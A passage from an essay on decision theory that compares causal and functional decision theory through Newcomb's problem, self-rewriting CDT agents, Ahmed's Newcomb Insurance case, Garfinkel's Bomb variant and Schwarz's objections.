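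Bensinger proposed comparing actual average winnings, since the theories disagree about what "expected" means. Garfinkel objected that a gambler who takes bad bets and gets lucky hasn't chosen more rationally than one who takes good bets and loses. That is true of one gambler, but luck evens out over a large group. Among 1,000 FDT agents that Omega scanned at 6am, about 990 find the million and ten find nothing, so they average $990,000. Among 1,000 successors of CDT agents scanned at the same time, about ten get $1,001,000 and the other 990 get $1,000, so they average $11,000.

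Among the same 2,000 agents, successors with a full box leave with $1,000 more than FDT agents with a full box, and the gap is the same among those with an empty box. Schwarz prefers this sort of comparison. He thinks it is somewhat better to test a theory by how well it does across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about", and selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He says he can't prove that his test is the better one. Abram Demski disagrees with him. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under the whole arrangement, including how often they face a full box.

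I don't think the leftover two-boxing should move anyone who was undecided about Newcomb's problem. It counts as a failure only if you already think one-boxing is right when you can't influence the prediction, and that was the original question. Raising the stakes doesn't change this much. Bensinger suggests a version in which you earn $100 if you take both boxes, but if you take one, you earn $100,000 and your child survives. Most people will feel drawn to taking one box, but a causal decision theorist will say that the child's fate was settled before you walked in, and will sadly take the $100.

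### Changing its mind without learning anything

Other objections don't depend on how many boxes the agent should take. In Soares and Fallenstein's timeline, the agent would pay for cooperative code at t=1 and pay to avoid the same code at t=3, after the copying, even though its values are the same at both times. You can find that odd without an opinion on whether it should cooperate at t=4.

An agent running at 5am would have wanted its later self to one-box on a 6am scan, yet at 7am it writes a clause that makes its successor two-box on that scan. This reversal is odd, but it doesn't account for everything the successor loses. Two alien AIs from unconnected civilisations never had a moment when either had a causal reason to want cooperative code, so they have nothing to reverse, and anyone who thinks they should cooperate needs another argument. The rewrite also ends the reversals, because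 the successor keeps judging by the 7am standard. The clause only preserves the results of reversals that happened before the agent could edit its code.

A separate complaint is that binding oneself can cost money. Suppose the rewrite costs $50,000 in computing time. A CDT agent that expects one Newcomb problem with a later prediction will pay, because the new code is worth $979,000 to it. An agent that already takes one box doesn't need to. The $50,000 is a loss by CDT's own standard, so the complaint isn't circular, but I don't find it very damaging. People pay for contracts and deposits because other people act on their expectations, and we don't usually blame a theory of rationality for the legal fees. An FDT agent would have to pay the same sort of fee before meeting a mind reader who rewards followers of some other theory. The complaint also doesn't apply to an agent that can edit its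 code for free.

### Ahmed's principle for sequences

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory (EDT), argues from the two-boxer's own reasons. Schwarz presents and answers his argument in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

The simplest argument for two-boxing rests on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences: you shouldn't make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would make you better off. He describes a case, Newcomb Insurance, in which following CDT violates the sequential version.

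The transparent box is empty this time, and the opaque box holds $100 only if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, you have to bet on whether her prediction was correct. If you bet that it was, you win $25 or lose $75. If you bet that it wasn't, you win $75 or lose $25. You are almost certain that she foresaw your choice of boxes. The totals are:

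| What you do | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, you will bet that she was right. Knowing this, you should take one box if you think she foresaw one, since you then get $125 instead of $25. If you think she foresaw two, you should take both, since you then get $25 instead of −$75. Either choice is stable, and Schwarz's preferred version of CDT picks the better one, so you take one box, bet that she was right and expect $125. But the bottom row pays $50 more than the top row in both columns, so you know that another pair of choices would have paid more. The second row likewise pays $50 more than the third. Ahmed concludes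 that the original principle, and with it the simplest argument for two-boxing, is "completely unmotivated".

Of the two principles, Schwarz thinks the sequential one lacks support. The reason to obey the original principle is that you should make the most of your situation, and at any moment you control only your present choice. You should treat your future choices like another person's. Two prisoners who both confess would have done better if both had kept quiet, but neither could bring that about alone, so that gives neither a reason to keep quiet. Likewise, when you take the one box, it doesn't matter that you would do better by taking both and then betting against the predictor, because you know you wouldn't bet against her.

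On his version of CDT, the best plan isn't one that you could carry out step by step. He admits that this is puzzling, because your goals don't change between the boxes and the bet and you learn nothing that matters. He replies that someone who can't choose a whole plan has no reason to evaluate whole plans.

This defence doesn't cover a CDT agent that can edit its own code, because such an agent can choose a whole plan. Whether it needs a defence again depends on when it rewrites itself. If it does so before the predictor scans it, her prediction will follow the plan. Taking both boxes and betting against her would then almost certainly lose $25, while taking one box and betting on her would bring $125. The agent installs the second plan, and no alternative would have made it better off. If it rewrites itself after the scan, it treats her prediction as fixed and chooses among all four plans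 at once. Schwarz calculates that such an agent can't settle on any of them. If the predictor can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent wavers between the two plans that bet against her and expects $75. So the late rewriter avoids the pairs of choices that Ahmed objects to, but it expects $50 less than an agent that chooses one step at a time.

Ahmed's argument has independent force because it doesn't assume that one-boxing is right. It is a problem for causal agents that can't bind themselves but think they should never pass up a known improvement. I think Schwarz's answer is good enough for these agents, though it commits him to treating his later self as a stranger.

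### Making things worse

Garfinkel's main reason for leaning towards CDT is a principle he calls "Don't Make Things Worse", which says that it isn't rational to take a decision that would definitely make things worse. He illustrates it with a variant of the philosopher Will MacAskill's case Bomb. Omega puts a million dollars in a transparent box if she predicts that you will open it, and a bomb if she predicts that you won't. She is wrong about once in a trillion times. You walk in and see a bomb. You can leave and go home to your family and a long life, or open the box and die horribly. Garfinkel finds opening the box deeply irrational.

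Suppose Omega predicts what you would do on seeing the bomb. A CDT agent that expects her to scan its new code will compare two policies. Code that would open the box even with a bomb inside is worth almost $1,000,000, minus a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. Code that would leave it closed is worth almost nothing. The first is better unless the agent values its life at more than a billion billion dollars. So the successor opens the box and blows itself up if it sees a bomb that Omega put there after reading the new code. If she used a 6am scan instead, the successor walks away, so it follows the principle only for earlier predictions.

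Garfinkel is comfortable with this. He compares the rewrite to taking a pill that turns you into someone who would open the box. He thinks taking the pill would be rational, although it may lead you to do something irrational and horrifying later. He finds his principle far more compelling than one that forbids committing to any policy that will sometimes make things worse.

Bensinger replied that a general policy of following Garfinkel's principle itself makes things worse. Demski compared people who object to opening the box with a gambler who takes a bet at astronomical odds in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. Garfinkel could accept both points, since he agrees that a policy of opening the box is worth adopting and denies only that this makes it rational to open the box later.

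Another participant pressed Garfinkel on where the intuition comes from. "A rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds about as obvious as Garfinkel's wording, and by that principle the successor isn't rational. If people's intuitions don't distinguish that finely between acts, policies and persons, they don't support CDT alone. I think this is the best objection to Garfinkel in the exchange. He replied that his own intuitions did distinguish them, which is hard to dispute, but it makes his argument depend heavily on how one person reacts to phrasing.

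One commenter who explained the case in updateless terms also had some doubt. The commenter said that seeing the bomb in effect makes you stop caring about the worlds in which the box holds a million. Since people do change in this way, the commenter wasn't sure what people ought to do, and thought this made the updateless answer less of a "slam-dunk".

Nate Soares denies that LDT agents break the principle at all. His notes on Carlsmith's essay discuss Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a causal decision theorist says that paying the driver makes you definitely worse off because you are already in town. Soares answers that if the driver read you accurately, there is no outcome in which you are in town and don't pay. The alternative to paying is dying in the desert, so paying makes things better. This is a strange thing to believe when you are already in town, and he grants that people may fairly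 call it crazy. But it shows that "worse" means worse than what would otherwise have happened, and the two theories disagree about what that is. Garfinkel's principle supports CDT only if you already imagine the alternatives as CDT does, so the argument for the exception clause is circular in the same way as the argument against it.

### Does the successor favour LDT or CDT?

A CDT agent that thinks carefully about its future ends up acting as LDT recommends in every later prediction, and some LDT supporters see this as a partial conversion to LDT. But wanting to be a one-boxer before the prediction isn't unique to LDT. Bensinger himself says that EDT, CDT and updateless theories all recommend one-boxing in strictly future cases. The theories differ over predictions the agent can no longer causally affect, and there the successor chooses as the original CDT agent would. A CDT agent would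 also rewrite itself to choose alphabetically if a predictor rewarded that, and nobody takes this as evidence that choosing alphabetically is rational.

The case for CDT is that it gets most of the gains without being revised. The parent only has to suppose that it installs some program at 7am, which is an ordinary event. FDT has the agent suppose mathematical falsehoods, and Schwarz points out that when mathematicians do this, they let anything follow, including contradictions. By that method, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could have been true. This is very close to what the parent supposes at the rewrite, except that the parent imagines becoming that kind of agent at 7am. Schwarz's version would let it imagine having been one all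 along, so the supposition would also cover the 6am scan.

It is also not obvious that one should always want a decision theory to reach back so far. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he strongly values existing, even miserably, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A successor of CDT stays childless, because his father's decision came long before any rewrite of his own, and has a much better life. One reader objected that if every ancestor reasoned like this with perfect reliability, no line of men who chose childlessness could have started. Schwarz answered that he had never meant the resemblance between father and son to be perfect.

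The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The man's existence corresponds to the million he can already see, and a childless life corresponds to the extra thousand. Many people who would leave the thousand behind will still think he should stay childless. They might say that a predictor studies you and a father doesn't, but that difference doesn't matter in FDT, so they too are dividing the past into parts that their choice should take into account and parts that it shouldn't.
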